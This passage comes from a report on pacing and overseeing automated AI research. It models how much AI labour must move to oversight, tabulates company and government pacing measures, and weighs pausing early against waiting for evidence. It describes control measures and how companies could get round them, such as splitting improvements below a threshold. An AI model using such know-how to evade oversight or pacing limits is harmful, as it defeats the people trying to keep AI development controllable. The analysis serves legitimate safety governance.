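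To remove the singularity, the share of AI labour moved off capabilities work has to grow as the software improves. Each doubling of software quality also doubles the AI labour available. Suppose the company lets capabilities labour grow only 1.65-fold each time. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.65^1.40, or 2.01, which cancels the factor of 2.01 by which new ideas get harder to find, so growth is exponential. The company must have moved 47 per cent of its AI labour by the time the software is ten times as good as today's, and 85 per cent by the time it is a thousand times as good. Capabilities research would still expand, because the remaining 15 per cent of a workforce a thousand times larger is almost 150 times the original workforce.

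Outsiders would find such a rule hard to enforce, because a company could label its capabilities research as oversight, and some work is both. For example, training a system to follow instructions more reliably makes it both easier to control and better at research.

Removing the singularity does not ensure that oversight keeps pace. Li and colleagues give an example in which oversight research gets harder quickly as it advances. The company moves enough AI labour to oversight to hold the growth of capabilities to an exponential rate. If capabilities and oversight both start at 1, then by the time capabilities reach a million, 99.9 per cent of the AI labour is working on oversight, but oversight has reached only about 1,400.

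Li and colleagues warn against concluding that fixed safety spending is useless, since it can still gain time. They also say that the ratio of two such numbers is only an assumed measure of whether oversight is adequate. They suggest measuring how much companies spend on oversight research, how much that research gains from extra labour, and how quickly it gets harder.

### What companies and governments have adopted or proposed

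Some laws require AI companies to report on safety. Chan and colleagues find that these laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside the companies or do not specify which indicators to report. The main limits on pace are either voluntary or still only proposed.

| Measure | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | A halt to development at the critical level until adequate safeguards are specified | OpenAI |
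| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Published safety plans and risk reports | Mainly Anthropic |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | International work on tools for slowing automated AI development | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's three steps (September 2026) | Evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on pace, global cooperation | The evaluators, for the first step |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | The auditor, with no legal penalty |
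| Priorities of Chan and colleagues | Visibility into automated research, ways to constrain it, preparation for its effects | Governments and independent auditors |
| Amodei's proposals for federal law (November 2026) | Risk assessments, audits and compulsory waits | A government agency or licensed auditors |
| OpenAI's proposed ceiling (November 2026) | Proof of safeguards before each higher level of capability | Not specified |

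A company can withdraw a voluntary limit when it becomes a disadvantage. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, as Semafor and Transformer reported, it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a careful company can fall behind a faster rival. But it means the limit would no longer apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

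In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which notes that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, so that the option would exist, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. One signatory commented that a slowdown would work only if countries did it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

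On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Policymakers had mixed reactions, White wrote in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a plan for companies to police themselves.

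The most detailed proposals came on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is satisfied by January, and will extend the delay if it is not.

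UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* describes federal legislation that Amodei also proposed. For about 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a regulator could extend that period. For the first 14 days after training any model, the company could not use it for capabilities research. Safety work would be exempt, at least in part. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

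Regulators can apply this rule without foreseeing what a new model might do wrong, but they have to decide what "significantly more capable" means. A company could replace one large improvement with ten small ones, each just below the threshold, and wait only 14 days each time. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, here found by a company. Regulators could prevent it by applying the threshold to the total improvement since the last full wait. Even then, growth could remain faster than exponential, as it did with a three-month delay in the model of Li and colleagues.

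OpenAI's leaders proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise in stages. To move up a stage, a company would have to show reliable protection against the risks at that level, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model was doing. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity is also a very indirect measure of danger, because it doesn't show whether a model can hack a computer or would try to.

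Luuk raises a dilemma for any plan to limit intelligence. If progress is fast, nobody can restrain a running system faster than it improves, so the protection must already be in place. If progress is slow enough for people to intervene, they also have time to restrict what the system can do and know. This is a good reason not to rely on restraining a system in an emergency, but a weaker objection to OpenAI's plan, which would require a company to prove its safeguards before building the more capable system.

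The two companies disagree most clearly about enforcement. Amodei wants a public authority that can ban the release of a dangerous model, while UA.News notes that OpenAI specifies neither the government's role nor any penalty. An agreement among the companies alone could break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

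Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, thought people could prepare for the future without predicting it. They called predictability "irrelevant" and thought preparation required a foundation of knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and resilient institutions. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replies that each of these depends on prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, attention to the present helps only if it reveals something about the future, and people have to predict which institutions will prove resilient.

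Crow and Sarewitz are right that preparation does not require accurate prediction. A town buys fire engines without knowing which house will burn, but it does predict that some house will and that water will put out most fires. Bostrom makes the more general point that predictability is a matter of degree. Learning from experience would be especially hard in an explosion, because each system might behave differently from the last and there would be little time between them. A compulsory 90-day wait relies on a much safer prediction, that people will find more problems if they have that time to look.

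Whether to act on uncertain evidence depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let F be the harm from acting on a false alarm and H the extra harm from waiting when the alarm is real. Acting early is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds F/(F + H). If H is nine times F, any probability above 10 per cent is enough. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to pause if they estimate F and H differently. H should include only the harm that the pause would prevent, which may be small if a rival carries on.

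We can estimate part of F. The monthly tests described earlier each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If every alarm triggered a six-week halt, a company would lose about three and a half weeks a year on average, or 7 per cent of its research time, even when there was nothing to detect. That seems a small loss for protection against a catastrophe, but the halts would also delay medical cures and other benefits, and managers who had stopped work for several false alarms might ignore a real one.

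Bad rules can also last. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. These limits stayed in force until 1896, so they applied to the first motor cars. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce this risk, but it could expire during an intelligence explosion. Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape rules that protect them from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas AI regulation is being debated openly.

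The argument against waiting for clear evidence is that it may arrive too late to use. If progress comes in doublings, even an ideal observer would recognize the explosion only one to three months before the model breaks down. Chan and colleagues add that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

People can avoid part of this dilemma by preparing early and acting later. Chan and colleagues recommend writing emergency plans, running war games, developing ways to verify agreements, and arranging with data centres how to pause particular AI research. None of this slows AI research in the meantime. If these preparations cut the response time from twelve months to one, people in Li and colleagues' example could wait until progress was almost ten times as fast as at the start. A speed-up that large would be much harder to mistake for ordinary progress.

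Preparing to pause AI research is also risky, because a government with the power to do so can misuse it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Giving independent auditors the evidence behind each pause would make such abuse easier to spot, but they could act quickly enough only if they already had access to the companies' data.
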